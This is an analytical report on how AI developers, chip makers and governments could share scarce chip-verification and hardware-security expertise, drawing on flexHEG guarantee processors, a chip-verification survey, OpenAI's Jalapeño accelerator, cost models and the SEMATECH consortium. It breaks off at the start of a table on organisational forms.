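# Pooling scarce chip-verification and hardware-security expertise across AI developers

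## Safety-critical AI chips and the few people able to check them

A chip, or a block inside a larger chip, is safety-critical if a safety or security claim about an AI system depends on it working correctly. For example, a developer might claim that nobody can copy its model off its servers, or that it kept a training run below an agreed size. Software can gather evidence for such a claim, but whoever controls the hardware it runs on can make it report whatever they like. The claim therefore depends on a small piece of silicon and on the people who can tell whether that silicon works as its designers intended.

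By most accounts, few people are able to check safety-critical AI chips, and many of them work for competing companies. Pooling means that AI developers, chip makers, test laboratories and governments share these people, their tools, a common design and access to manufacturing, instead of each hiring and building alone. Whether this is worth the effort depends on what the chips have to do, how much work it takes to check them, and how scarce the checkers are.

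### What the chips protect, and for whom

The most familiar kind is the root of trust, the block that checks a device's first code at start-up and vouches for the device's identity. During manufacture, the maker places a secret key inside the block, along with a public key that determines who may sign the device's firmware (the low-level software that runs before the operating system). When the device powers on, the block runs first. It computes a fingerprint of the next piece of code, checks the code's signature, and lets the code run only if the signature is valid. That code then checks the next piece, and so on. The block also stores the fingerprints and can sign them with its secret key to produce an attestation, a signed statement of what the device is and what software it runs.

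A root of trust protects a server's owner against someone who swapped the firmware, perhaps in a warehouse on the way to the data centre. It also lets outsiders check the firmware. A hospital, for example, can ask for the attestation before sending patient records to a rented machine. But this check does not detect bugs, so firmware with a serious bug still passes if its signature is valid.

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose a more ambitious device, a secure "guarantee processor" beside an AI chip that checks or enforces claims about what the chip is doing. They call the whole arrangement a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. A sealed enclosure holds the AI chip, its memory and the guarantee processor. All data entering or leaving the AI chip passes through the guarantee processor, which can read, encrypt and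 sign it. The processor can also exchange signed messages with guarantee processors in other enclosures. Thousands of devices can then combine their records into one statement, such as that training a model took fewer than a given number of operations, without revealing the exact number or anything else about the model.

The enclosure matters as much as the processor. If someone drills into it, a detection circuit wipes the secret keys, and in a stricter version it also blows microscopic fuses, permanently disabling the AI chip. Petrie and colleagues keep this circuit separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely. The processor's firmware might only report, or it might enforce rules set by either the chip's owner or a group of states that have to agree. The processor could also block the AI chip unless the owner installs a firmware update about every three months.

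The proof is meant mainly for rival governments. Petrie and colleagues start from the problem that each state hesitates to restrain its own AI industry without assurance about the others, and no inspector exists whom all of them would trust. The device would take the place of that inspector. They therefore require a fully open-source design that every party can audit, an enclosure that resists state-level attackers, and a supply chain that every party can monitor. At a later stage, they would have experts destructively disassemble sample components to check whether they match the design documents.

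Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that physical security of that standard could take several years to develop, and that early versions may have to be less secure. They also note that the device cannot detect what people do with a result, so a search for software vulnerabilities looks the same whether the searcher wants to repair them or exploit them. A version that enforces rules also gives somebody power over other people's computers, so they would require several major states to approve each rule.

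A narrower function attests to a chip's location or workload. It can be built into a root of trust, a guarantee processor or the accelerator itself (a chip designed for the heavy arithmetic of AI, such as a GPU). One way to check location is for a trusted server to send the chip a random number, which the chip signs and returns, and measure the delay. Because no signal travels faster than light, a round trip of 10 milliseconds means the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server. An export authority could use this to check that chips have not left the region where the buyer promised to keep them.

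Workload verification starts with confidential computing, features on current CPUs and GPUs that encrypt data in use and already include attestation. Petrie and colleagues would first verify the simplest claim, the number of operations in a training run. They also want evaluations in which the developer hides the model from the evaluator, the evaluator hides the questions from the developer, and both can trust the score.

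Securing these chips differs from ordinary computer security in who the attacker is. The chip's owner may well have the strongest motive to defeat a location check or a guarantee processor, and the owner has physical access to the device and plenty of time to work on it.

### From specification to a chip that someone has attacked

Following one requirement through the process helps show who has to do what. A security chip has a debug port that engineers use to read its memory during development. Once the chip ships, the port must stay closed, or anyone with the right cable can read the secret key.

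An architect specifies that the debug port is off in production mode. This takes someone who knows both the hardware and the attacks on it, because the rule leaves much undecided, including what the port should do just after power-on, before the chip has read which mode it is in.

A designer then writes the RTL (register-transfer level), the code that describes a chip's logic before it becomes a physical layout. RTL misleads programmers because it looks like an ordinary program, whose lines run one after another, but describes circuits that all operate at once, on every tick of a clock. The designer has to know the value of every signal on each tick, including the ticks during a reset when only part of the chip has started running.

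The next step is functional verification, which checks before manufacture that the design does what its specification requires. Verification engineers build a simulated environment around the design, feed it large numbers of randomised inputs, compare the outputs with a reference model, and track coverage, meaning how much of the design's behaviour the tests have exercised. If the chip's mode register holds the value "development" for a single tick after each reset, tests that check the port only after start-up will all pass, so somebody has to think of checking that tick.

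Formal verification would catch the bug. A specialist writes the requirement as a mathematical property, and a tool either proves that it holds in every reachable state or returns a sequence of inputs that breaks it. But the tool proves only the properties that someone wrote down, and it cannot handle a large design whole. Much of the specialist's skill is in reducing the problem to a size the tool can handle without making assumptions that rule out the bug.

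Physical designers place and wire the circuits and run the final checks, known as sign-off. These include static timing analysis, which confirms that signals arrive before the next clock tick. The finished layout is then sent to be manufactured, a step called tape-out, and mistakes are expensive from that point on. In Siemens' *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies*, Harry Foster, the company's chief scientist for verification, puts the cost of masks for a chip at the 3-nanometre node at tens of millions of dollars. A small security chip can use an older and much cheaper process, but a respin, a further manufacturing round to remove faults, still delays it by months.

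When the first chips of a new design come back from the factory, bring-up engineers power them up in a laboratory and use test equipment to find out how they behave. A firmware change can fix some faults, but not a fault in the start-up code that the factory etched into the chip.

The last is security evaluation, in which experts test a design or finished chip against logical and physical attacks. An evaluator might drop the supply voltage for a few nanoseconds just as the chip reads its mode, so that it reads "production" as "development" and opens the port. This can happen even though the RTL is correct and the formal proof is valid, because the proof assumes that stored bits keep their values. Evaluators need knowledge of electronics, statistics and cryptography, specialised equipment, and experience of where chips tend to break.

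A software security engineer can do part of this work. Threat modelling skills carry over, as do skills in reviewing protocols and firmware, and a guarantee processor would contain a lot of firmware. Knowing when a hardware design is finished does not carry over. Foster says semiconductor firms have spent decades learning which corner cases sink projects and when coverage is good enough to stop. He says software firms are used to shipping early and patching later, and underestimate verification at the outset. This is his judgement from experience, since he names no companies and gives no separate success rate for software firms, but hardware is clearly harder to patch than software.

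### What the 2026 verification survey measures

Siemens sells licensed electronic design automation (EDA) tools, the software engineers use to design and verify chips. With the Wilson Research Group, it also runs the industry's regular survey of how chip projects turn out. Siemens' *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) covers 604 qualified participants. Of these, 320 worked on IC/ASIC projects, which produce chips with fixed circuits, as a security chip would normally have. The other 284 worked on FPGAs, chips whose logic the user can reprogram after manufacture.

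In Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (Foster, 2026), only 5% of IC/ASIC respondents reported first-silicon success, down from 14.4% in 2024. First-silicon success means that the first manufactured version is good enough for production. Verification took about half of project time, and most projects were behind schedule.

Five per cent of 320 is only 16 people, so the figure is rough. Still, a random sample of 320 would have a margin of error of between two and three percentage points, and the fall is much larger. Siemens recruited participants in the same way in both years, so the comparison is reasonably fair. It had changed the method before 2024, so Foster's earlier remark that 14% was the lowest figure in more than twenty years deserves more caution. The sample also leans heavily towards CPUs, GPUs and AI accelerators, which are among the largest designs anyone attempts.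 A root of trust is far smaller, so its odds may not be one in twenty.

Foster does not think the data support any of the single explanations people offer for the fall, such as a shortage of verification engineers. He thinks chips now contain more processors and embedded software and carry more safety and security requirements, and that more goes wrong where these interact. Logic errors remain a major cause of respins, but respondents also reported contributions from firmware, power, clocking, timing and security. Foster adds that the study does not establish any of these as the cause of the decline.

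Siemens has a commercial interest in this explanation, since customers whose old methods no longer suffice may buy new tools, and Foster's 2025 post ends by recommending a Siemens product. But a shortage of engineers would give customers an equally good reason to buy automation, so this bias does not obviously explain why he plays the shortage down.

The survey's headline figures cover project outcomes and time. Measuring a shortage would require data on unfilled posts, the months it takes to fill one, and whether pay is rising faster than for other engineers. Foster's statement in 2025 that 60–70% of engineering effort "belongs" in verification does not measure a shortage either, because it is a recommendation, and effort is not the same as project time. The survey also provides little information about the number of evaluators who attack finished chips, because it covers design projects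 and these evaluators belong to a separate profession. The scarcity of people able to check a security chip is therefore a plausible inference from how hard the work is and how often it goes wrong, but these figures do not demonstrate it.

### Where the expertise sits

Chip vendors such as Nvidia and AMD have for decades employed people for every step from specification to bring-up. They also have security expertise from building security blocks into their own products. But an outside checker would most want to examine these vendors' chips, so having the vendors do the checking would create a conflict of interest.

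Design partners hold another large share of this expertise. Broadcom, the American semiconductor company, turns its customers' accelerator designs into manufacturable chips. The Japanese business magazine Toyo Keizai (2026) counts six customers for this service, including Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, and says Broadcom deliberately limits its AI business to six developers of frontier models. This is already a kind of pool, since one contractor's staff work for several fierce competitors at once and the competitors accept this. But the arrangement is private. Each customer pays for its own chip, no outsider learns what Broadcom's engineers found, and a seventh developer might not be accepted.

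Cloud companies also have their own accelerators: Google has the TPU, Amazon has Trainium and Microsoft has Maia. Before OpenAI's first tape-out, TechSpot reported that Microsoft, Google and Meta employed hundreds of engineers on such projects. Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) describes how AI developers are now following them to cut costs and depend less on Nvidia. These developers hire from one another. Clive Chan, OpenAI's second hardware engineer, left in June 2026 to join Anthropic's hardware team. The trade press covered his move, which suggests that the market for such engineers is probably thin, though this evidence is anecdotal.

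Independent laboratories have much of the skill in physically attacking chips. They test the chips in bank cards, passports and similar products for makers who need an outside evaluation, and they have more experience with small security chips than with AI servers. Electronic design automation (EDA) companies (the large ones are Siemens, Synopsys and Cadence) also employ verification specialists who help customers use the tools.

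AI developers have been recruiting people who can make fast accelerators, but most of the people who know how to attack a small chip with a voltage glitch work elsewhere.

### Jalapeño as a test of the shortage claim

OpenAI did not obviously struggle to produce a competitive chip, though a newcomer should if chip expertise is so scarce. In June 2026, it and Broadcom unveiled Jalapeño, an accelerator for inference (running trained models). Infobae's *OpenAI revela cómo diseñó el chip Jalapeño* (2026) reports that the team averaged fewer than 100 people over the project. TechRadar's earlier *Nvidia, look away! OpenAI is almost ready to deliver first prototype* put the team at 40 engineers. OpenAI (2026) says the chip took nine months from initial design to tape-out, which it believes is the fastest development of any chip in its class. Richard Ho, who leads OpenAI's hardware work, told Tom's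 Hardware in *This is how AI should be used* that 18 months to two years had been normal.

The nine months run from the first RTL to tape-out. In *OpenAI Jalapeño*, Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) count about 16 months from the first hiring in mid-2024 to tape-out in November 2025. The first chips came back from the foundry in May 2026. Tom's Hardware quotes Ho as dating the start of the work to November 2025, which does not fit because that is the month of tape-out. Counting back nine months from tape-out gives February 2025, which agrees with OpenAI's account of using its o3-mini model on the design from early that year. Ho also says the team made pragmatic trade-offs, such as avoiding difficult new techniques like stacking chips in three dimensions.

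AI did part of the work. The engineers used XLS, an open-source tool that turns code resembling ordinary software into Verilog, a language for RTL. Language models handle that kind of code well, and the team had them analyse, modify and generate parts of the design. Ho still kept the standard EDA tools for sign-off, for which he sees "no real alternative today". Xataka's *Diseñar un chip de IA suele llevar años* similarly reports that AI sped up the writing of the code, while the later physical stages still depended heavily on Broadcom and on human engineers. Ho told the press that OpenAI was not claiming that anyone could build such a chip using only Codex, its coding system.

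The figure of fewer than 100 people appears to describe OpenAI's side of the work. OpenAI designed the accelerator, its memory hierarchy and its interconnect, while Broadcom mainly did physical design and manufacturing and contributed networking technology of its own. A company needs few people on its own payroll when it can contract the rest of the work to a firm with decades of practice. The small headcount is therefore more an argument for sharing expertise than evidence that expertise is plentiful.

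Shan and colleagues report that a second stepping, or revision, of Jalapeño was already in the factory by August 2026. This version, B0, has roughly 25% better performance per watt than the first, A0. Tom's Hardware suspects design oversights in A0, though nobody outside OpenAI can confirm this. If B0 is the version that goes into volume production, Jalapeño would probably fall among the 95% in the Siemens survey that did not achieve first-silicon success. OpenAI was still working through production qualification when it published *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026).

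The number of engineers is a poor guide to whether a chip programme will succeed. Shan and colleagues say that Meta's and Microsoft's older accelerator programmes have yet to succeed. If TechSpot's figure of hundreds of engineers is right, a small team with the right people, a generous budget and good AI tools did better than much larger ones. That fits a shortage of particular people better than a general shortage of chip engineers.

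It is unclear whether any of this applies to a security chip, because Jalapeño has produced evidence that a chip works, not that it resists attack. Engineers can measure whether an accelerator runs known workloads quickly and correctly, and they usually find out when a result is wrong. Benchmarks would never reveal a flaw like the one-tick window in the debug port, and a security chip succeeds only if no attacker, over years, finds an input or a physical trick that breaks it.

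The design process differs too. At the Hot Chips conference, OpenAI's engineers described settling the specification as they designed the chip, with major changes up to the day they froze the RTL, according to ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). This is sensible for an accelerator that has to be finished quickly, but it would be close to disqualifying for a chip that outsiders must trust, because they need a fixed specification to check against and a late change can invalidate proofs and reviews that engineers have just completed.

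A smaller design provides more direct evidence. In a later post, *Advancing chip design with OpenAI models*, OpenAI describes asking successive models to improve the throughput of two open-source processor cores. One was Ibex, the core inside OpenTitan, an open-source root of trust. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI helped AMD improve its upcoming flagship GPU design by 14% PPA* reports that a design scored zero if it did not work or took up more than 16 times the original area, and that the newest model did best by a wide margin. So AI systems can now rework the kind of processor that a security chip contains, but the scoring did not reward resistance to attack. Security chips often carry redundant circuits solely to detect glitches, and an optimiser rewarded for speed and small area has a strong incentive to remove them.

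According to the same post, the model used Synopsys tools in work on production chips to verify that each rewrite preserved a block's behaviour. Where an independent tool can confirm the result, it matters much less who or what wrote the code. Models whose work can be checked this way could quickly ease the shortage of people who write testbenches and proofs, given how much they improved during Jalapeño's development. Developers would still need people to decide which properties are worth proving, and people to attack the finished chip. A rival or regulator also has little reason to accept a developer's chip just because the developer's own AI checked it.

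Jalapeño weakens the broad claim that chip engineers are too scarce for AI developers to build chips. It barely affects the narrower claim that few people can independently assure a security chip, though the number of such people is still unmeasured.

### Four developers that need the same chip

The four AI developers in this example, A, B, C and D, are invented, but their situations are not unusual. All four train large models and compete for the same customers. A has developed its own accelerator with a design partner and employs about a hundred chip engineers, very few of whom work on security. B rents computing power from a cloud company that makes its own chips. C buys accelerators from a vendor and installs them in its own data centres. D is the smallest, and its hardware team is two people who negotiate with suppliers.

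Each needs the same small auxiliary security chip, which sits on the server board beside the accelerators. It checks the board's firmware at start-up, holds the keys that decrypt the model, and signs statements about what software is running and where the board is. Later versions might perform some of the functions of a guarantee processor. Petrie and colleagues recommend something close to it as an early research project, in the form of an open-source block that could extend OpenTitan or Caliptra (another open root of trust). The chip doesn't make a model faster or more capable, and no customer will choose A over C because of it.

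If the four companies work separately, each has to find the full range of specialists, from the architect to the evaluator who tests chips with voltage glitching. It needs some of them for the whole project and others for only a few weeks. A specialist needed for six weeks in two years is hard to hire, and a company can easily do without one until something breaks. Company A could perhaps manage, but Company D could not and would buy whatever was available.

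Separate designs also increase the amount of checking. Suppose four developers each have their own chip design, and each wants to examine the chips on which its three rivals' claims rest. That takes twelve examinations, plus the four that the developers carry out on their own chips. If they share one design, each developer examines it once, for a total of four examinations, and a government or large customer has one chip to study instead of four.

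However, a flaw in the shared chip would affect all four companies, and an attacker who found it would not need to find another. The companies also have different accelerators, release dates and weak points in their data centres. Engineers will have to ask about these to check the chip properly, and some of them will have come from a competitor.

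## Deciding what to share and what each developer keeps

The four rival developers have to agree on what each will share before their engineers start asking each other questions. Even sharing only the security chip can reveal information about the rest of a developer's business. The chip's specification describes the boards it will sit on, and tests recorded on a real server show what the server was doing. An engineer whom developer A lends to the pool may already know when A plans to launch its next accelerator.

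### Three questions for each asset

The developers can list everything the project needs and ask three questions about each item.

- Does it win customers? If a buyer might choose A over C because of it, A keeps it.
- Does it reveal product plans? If so, the owner removes the revealing part before sharing the rest, or gives it only to neutral staff who may not pass it on.
- Does one member's failure harm the others? If so, the agreement should oblige members to share it, even when the owner would rather not.

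Each company answers the questions about customers and plans for the assets it owns, because only it knows what its buyers pay for. All four should answer the question about harm together, because a company that has just found a weakness in its own server has a strong incentive to decide that no one else needs to know.

The items need to be fairly small. "The test suite" is too broad, for example, because it covers both tests written from the common specification, which reveal nothing, and recordings of C's own traffic, which reveal a lot. For the four developers' chip, a first pass might look like this:

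| Asset | Wins customers? | Reveals plans? | One failure harms others? | Decision and reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | No | Only where it describes future boards | Yes | Share, because a gap in the requirements reaches every member. Each keeps its board details in a private annex. |
| RTL of the security chip | No | No | Yes | Share, because four versions would mean four sets of bugs. Accelerator RTL stays at home. |
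| Test suites | No | Recorded traffic does | Yes | Share tests of the common specification, because a missing test leaves everyone exposed. Keep the recordings. |
| Formal proofs | No | No | Yes | Share, along with the assumptions, because a proof with a false assumption misleads everyone who relies on it. |
| Attack findings | Rarely | Where they describe a member's data centre | Yes | Share anything about the common chip at once, because the same attack works on all four. Remove site details. |
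| Tools | Rarely | Scripts may name unreleased products | Sometimes | Share test benches and cleaned-up scripts, because rewriting them gains nobody anything. EDA tools depend on the vendor's licence. |
| Staff time | Yes, for accelerator designers | Yes, through who is free and when | Yes | Lend security specialists for fixed periods, because one absence can delay everyone. Keep accelerator designers. |
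| Manufacturing slots | Yes, for accelerators | Yes, through volumes and dates | Yes | Share the security chip's production run, because a delay hits all four. Only neutral staff see each member's order. |

Attack findings are probably the hardest of these to handle. Suppose an engineer from B discovers that a brief voltage drop opens the debug port on C's boards, partly because C left out a filter. The finding concerns both the common chip and C's product. A and D need to know how large a drop opens the port and at what moment, because their boards may have the same problem, but they do not need to know whose board it was or how many are in service. The agreement should specify this division in advance, since C will be reluctant to share once the flaw is found.

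Staff time is hard to share because the people most useful to the pool are also useful elsewhere. A developer can formally meet its obligation by sending whomever its accelerator team can spare. The pool is failing when the lent staff get steadily more junior, or when members share attack findings only after fixing their own servers, even if every member is technically contributing.

The answers also change over time. Some items become shareable later, such as a launch date after the launch, while others may stop being shareable. If hospitals began to insist on attestation, for example, A might decide that its version was a selling point and stop contributing improvements. The members should therefore repeat the exercise at each project milestone and watch for items moving from "share" to "keep".

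Neutral staff who hold orders and dates serve another purpose too, because competition law limits what rivals may tell each other.

### What pooling saves

A simple cost model helps to show when the effort is worthwhile. All the numbers in it are illustrative. Suppose a developer working alone would spend F engineer-years on the part of the chip that all of them need. If N developers pool the work, each spends

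F(1 + c)/N + s

where c is the coordination overhead, as a fraction of the common work, and s is the extra work each member does to fit a shared chip into its own systems. Take four developers, 40 engineer-years of common work, an overhead of 0.5 and 5 engineer-years of extra integration. The pool's work grows from 40 to 60 engineer-years because of meetings, compromises and reviews. Each member's quarter is 15, and integration brings it to 20. Alone it would have spent 40.

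The pool breaks even, and saves nobody anything, at each of these values:

| What goes wrong | N | F | c | s | Each member's cost, pooled or alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination takes more than twice as much work as the chip | 4 | 40 | 2.5 | 5 | 40 |
| The shared chip fits nobody's systems well | 4 | 40 | 0.5 | 25 | 40 |
| Two members leave and overhead rises | 2 | 40 | 0.75 | 5 | 40 |
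| The common part is very small | 4 | 8 | 0.5 | 5 | 8 |

In general, pooling is worthwhile if s is less than F(1 − (1 + c)/N), so once 1 + c reaches N, it is not worthwhile however easy integration is. Flamm and Wang (2003), in *SEMATECH Revisited*, derive an equivalent limit for SEMATECH, the American chip-manufacturing consortium founded in 1987. If N members split the cost equally, joining is worthwhile only when a dollar of joint research is worth more than 1/N of a dollar spent in-house. With an overhead of 0.5, an engineer-year in the four developers' pool is worth two-thirds of one spent in-house, well above the required quarter.

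Perhaps the easiest value in the model to underestimate is s. Issues in Science and Technology's *Collaborative R&D*, a review of American research partnerships, reports that companies had to keep doing some of the same work themselves to absorb the joint results. Avoiding duplication therefore saved less than it appeared to, and small firms found the extra work hardest to afford, a problem D would also have.

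Overhead will probably also grow with membership. If it rises in proportion to the number of pairs of members who have to agree, a c of 0.5 for four members becomes 0.83 for five and 2.33 for eight. Each of five members would then spend 19.7 engineer-years, hardly less than each of four, and each of eight would spend 21.7. Adding members therefore soon stops saving labour, though a larger pool may still be worth having, for instance because a government trusts it more.

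The four companies also start from different positions. A has its own chip engineers and might need only 25 engineer-years to do the job alone. If its share were 20 engineer-years, it would save only 5 by joining, while supplying many of the best people. D could buy a chip instead of joining, and an equal share of the work would occupy its two-person hardware team for a decade. D will therefore have to contribute money, and A will want something in return for its expertise. How they settle this depends on the organisation they choose.

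### What pooling does to scrutiny

Pooling saves labour by doing shared work once, including checking the design. Suppose, for illustration, that any one team reviewing a design has a 0.4 probability of missing a particular flaw. If four teams review the design and their misses are independent, the probability that all four miss the flaw is 0.4⁴, or about 0.026. If their misses are fully correlated, so that either all of them miss it or none do, the probability stays at 0.4.

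It is useful to compare a single shared review with four companies working alone. Suppose each has its own design with one flaw of this kind, and one team to review it. On average 1.6 of the four ship a flawed chip. With one shared design and one review, the average is still 1.6, but the risk is distributed very differently:

| | Nobody ships a flaw | All four ship a flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Four designs, one review each | 13% | 2.6% |
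| One shared design, one review | 60% | 40% |

The pool usually does better, but when it does worse, no member has unaffected servers to move its work to. Most buyers of a security chip would probably care more about the right-hand column.

 

Real reviews fall somewhere between independent and fully correlated, and even a little correlation matters. If one flaw in ten is of a kind that the four teams either all catch or all miss, the probability that a flaw survives all four reviews rises from 0.026 to 0.063. If half of all flaws are like that, it rises to 0.21. Teams can miss the same flaw because they read the same specification, use the same tools and learned from the same published attacks. If the specification omits what the debug port does in the first tick after a reset, four teams checking the RTL against it may all pass the design.

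A pool therefore cannot provide both the full labour saving and four full reviews. The figure of 20 engineer-years assumes that the members check the chip once between them. Verification took about half of project time in the Siemens survey, so suppose that checking accounts for 20 of the 40 engineer-years. Each further review then adds another 20, or 5 per member, if the reviewers work separately and add no coordination overhead. With one review, each member contributes 20 engineer-years in total and the chance of a miss is 0.4. With two reviews, the figures are 25 and 0.16; with three, 30 and 0.064; and with four, 35 and 0.026. Even four reviews take less labour than the 40 engineer-years each member would spend alone, but most of the saving is gone. The second review looks like the most worthwhile addition, since it reduces the chance of a miss by more than the third and fourth combined.

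These figures hold only if the reviews are independent, because a second team that repeats the first team's checklist adds very little. A separate reviewer should write its own list of attacks before reading anyone else's, use different tools where it can, and report to someone other than the design team's manager.

Members can also add diversity through a second implementation, in which a separate team writes its own RTL from the same specification. Engineers then feed both versions the same inputs and investigate every difference. If writing the second version takes 20 engineer-years, each member contributes 5 more, the same as for a second review. This should be a good way to find coding mistakes, but a poor way to find mistakes in the specification, because both versions inherit them. Two members could also ship one version and two the other, so that a coding flaw reached only half the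 group. But that amounts to two pools of two, and each member would contribute 35 engineer-years.

The members can estimate how correlated two teams' misses are by planting known flaws in a copy of the design. If each team misses 40 of 100 planted flaws and their misses are independent, about 16 flaws should escape both teams. If 35 escape both, the second team adds little, because it finds only 5 of the 40 flaws the first team missed. Planted flaws may be easier to find than real ones, so the result is a rough guide.

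Chip makers have made a shared mistake before. *The Evolving Role of Semiconductor Consortia in the United States and Japan* (Ham, Linden and Appleyard, 1998) follows two consortia that tried to move the industry to larger, 300-millimetre silicon wafers. In November 1997 chip makers expected seven pilot lines to be running the next year. None were, because demand fell and the older wafers improved faster than planned. Equipment suppliers that had kept to the common timetable, at a cost of $25 million or more per tool, were worse off than those that had ignored it. The error was in a forecast rather than a design, but it spread in the same way, because many companies relied on one judgement. Issues in Science and Technology calls the general danger "collective myopia".

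### SEMATECH as a test of the sorting rule

SEMATECH is a useful test because its members were fierce competitors and had to learn by trial what they would share. Fourteen American semiconductor companies formed it in 1987, when Japanese firms were taking their markets. *High-tech R&D subsidies* (Irwin and Klenow, 1996) reports that it had a budget of about $200 million a year and that the Defense Department paid just under half. Members contributed 1% of their semiconductor sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. They also lent SEMATECH about 220 of its 400 technical staff in Austin, Texas, for 6 to 30 months each.

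Link, Teece and Finan (1996), in *Estimating the Benefits from Collaboration*, describe SEMATECH's original mission as running a pilot factory where members could improve their manufacturing processes together. Grindley, Mowery and Silverman (1994), in *SEMATECH and collaborative research*, conclude that this proved hard to achieve and that the consortium turned to generic technology and the firms that supply manufacturing equipment. The new goals were more modest but produced tangible results.

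In its second year, SEMATECH moved from projects among chip makers to projects between chip makers and their suppliers. Contracts with suppliers rose from roughly 20% of the 1988 budget to over 60% of the 1991 budget. Ham and colleagues, drawing on an earlier study, say the main reason for the change was that members did not want to share process knowledge that their success in the market depended on.

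The three questions sort these assets the same way. A chip maker that gets more working chips from each wafer can charge less, so process knowledge wins customers. That knowledge may also reveal which products the company is preparing to make. If one member's factory runs badly, its rivals benefit. Manufacturing equipment is different, because all the members bought it from outside firms and no chip buyer cared who helped test it. If American suppliers failed, every member would depend more on Japanese ones. This match is only weak support for the rule, since anyone proposing it now already knows how SEMATECH turned out.

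Sorting assets by competitive risk identifies what rivals can agree to share, but that may not be what they most need. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, recalled in proceedings published by the National Academies that Japanese plants produced two to three times as many wafers in a given time as American plants using the same equipment. Much of the American problem must therefore have been in how companies ran their factories, which they would not discuss with each other.

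SEMATECH's move to working with suppliers created a new problem with secrets. *A Report to Congress* (Advisory Council on Federal Participation in SEMATECH, 1990) argued that chip makers and suppliers needed close relations, including sharing proprietary designs. Suppliers worried that their designs would leak to competing suppliers through the consortium. SEMATECH therefore ran most equipment projects at the suppliers' own sites, and the suppliers generally kept the intellectual property. The four AI developers should expect the same worry from the cloud company that serves B and the vendor that sells accelerators to C. Neither company is a member, but the pool's engineers will need to know how both companies' boards start up. The questions about customers and plans therefore have to cover suppliers' assets too.

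Not all members accepted the change. LSI Logic and Micron announced their withdrawal in January 1992, and Harris followed a year later. Irwin and Klenow report that all three complained that SEMATECH had stopped developing advanced processes and was handing cash to equipment companies. A pool that settles on assets that are safe to share can still lose members who joined for something else. According to MIT Technology Review (2011), T.J. Rodgers, the chief executive of Cypress Semiconductor, called SEMATECH an "exclusive country club" of large chip makers that for too long did not share technology with smaller companies. Executives at smaller companies also said they could not spare their best engineers for a year or more.

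### What the studies of SEMATECH found

Irwin and Klenow compared research spending at members and non-members of the consortium, using accounts from 71 companies between 1970 and 1993. They considered two explanations for why companies might join. Under "commitment", members agree to fund research that helps the whole industry and that each would otherwise leave to others, so total spending should rise. Spending should fall under "sharing", because members stop paying separately for the same work. Irwin and Klenow estimated that membership reduced research spending by about 1.4% of sales, or some $300 million a year for the group. This supported the sharing explanation, under which the government had no need to subsidise the consortium because members would gain from it anyway.

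The sharing explanation is close to the cost model above, so the result would be encouraging if it were reliable. But the sample included only 6 of the 14 members, and the estimates for investment and productivity were too imprecise to show anything. Profits rose at member companies relative to others, but the paper does not credit SEMATECH with the industry's recovery, which coincided with a weaker dollar and a trade agreement with Japan.

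Flamm and Wang obtained some of the original data and found that the published tables had swapped two sets of results, that one estimate was about a hundred times too large, and that many of the companies classified as semiconductor firms did not make chips. When they corrected the sample, added 46 companies and extended the period to 1998, the estimates varied considerably with the method. They concluded that, to the extent such estimates could be trusted, SEMATECH seemed to have reduced its members' spending somewhat.

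They also disagree about what a fall in spending would mean. Irwin and Klenow assume that joint research replaces research a company would have done itself. Flamm and Wang give an example in which joint research leads companies to do more. Two companies each have to complete the same three preliminary projects before starting a product of their own, and at full cost neither product is worthwhile. If they split the preliminary work, both products may become profitable, and total research spending rises. This could easily happen with the security chip. D might offer confidential services to hospitals only because the pool had made the chip affordable. If D's security spending then rose, a board that judged the pool by headcount saved would mistake that success for a failure.

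Link and colleagues calculated members' private rates of return on a sample of projects that SEMATECH had completed by April 1993. *Models for an Ultraviolet-C Research and Development Consortium* quotes their conclusion, which was favourable. Flamm and Wang point out that the companies had never tracked these benefits consistently, which makes their answers somewhat suspect. When a company would not guess at a benefit, the study counted it as zero, so it may well have understated the return. The study did not examine what members spent on their own research, so it cannot settle the dispute over the $300 million.

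A third line of evidence comes from John Horrigan's 1996 dissertation, summarised by Flamm and Wang, on how share prices moved after SEMATECH's technical announcements. Companies that both made chips and used them in their own systems, such as IBM and Hewlett-Packard, gained strongly, while companies that mainly sold chips, such as Intel and AMD, gained little. The four AI developers would use the security chip rather than sell it, which puts them closer to IBM. However, share prices show only what investors expected the work to achieve.

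Perhaps the most persuasive evidence of SEMATECH's value is that its members kept paying after government funding ended in 1996, and contributed more than they had before. To Flamm and Wang, the only certain finding about SEMATECH is that a substantial portion of its members thought it was worth the money. The continued payments are weaker evidence for the original plan, because by then SEMATECH had dropped most of what it set out to do.

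SEMATECH's experience applies best to the question of what rivals will share. The security chip resembles manufacturing equipment more than process knowledge, so the four developers should find it easier to agree than SEMATECH's founders did. The experience applies less well to funding, because SEMATECH had a large subsidy while it was still working out its purpose, and to joint design, because SEMATECH did not design chips.

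It provides almost no guidance on scrutiny. The effect of a bad tool soon shows in a factory's output, but a security chip with a serious flaw can work normally for years. None of these studies measured whether joint work caught more or fewer mistakes than separate work. Link and Finan (1997), in *Quantifying the private returns to collaborative research*, explain that detailed evaluations of consortia are rare partly because managers and members expect them to lack rigour. The four developers could avoid some of that difficulty by recording, from the first month, the hours spent on common work, coordination and integration, which team found each flaw, and which teams had already missed it.

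## Choosing an organisation, its funding and its staff

The four developers know roughly what they will share, but they still need an organisation that can sign contracts with test laboratories and pay engineers. Its form largely determines who employs the engineers, which matters most when A's accelerator is running late and A wants its staff back.

As an illustration, if an engineer-year costs $400,000, including tools and office space, the 60 engineer-years of common work would cost $24 million. A second independent review would bring the total to $32 million, or $8 million per member, excluding manufacturing. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, proposes spending about $30 million over three years on a guarantee processor and its enclosure. The two figures are close partly by coincidence, because the projects differ in scope. IFP's device is more ambitious than the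 security chip, but its programme would stop at a working prototype and leave the product to industry.

### Five forms, and who would want each

| Form | Who employs the experts | Who pays | Who decides | Who owns the results | How a member leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
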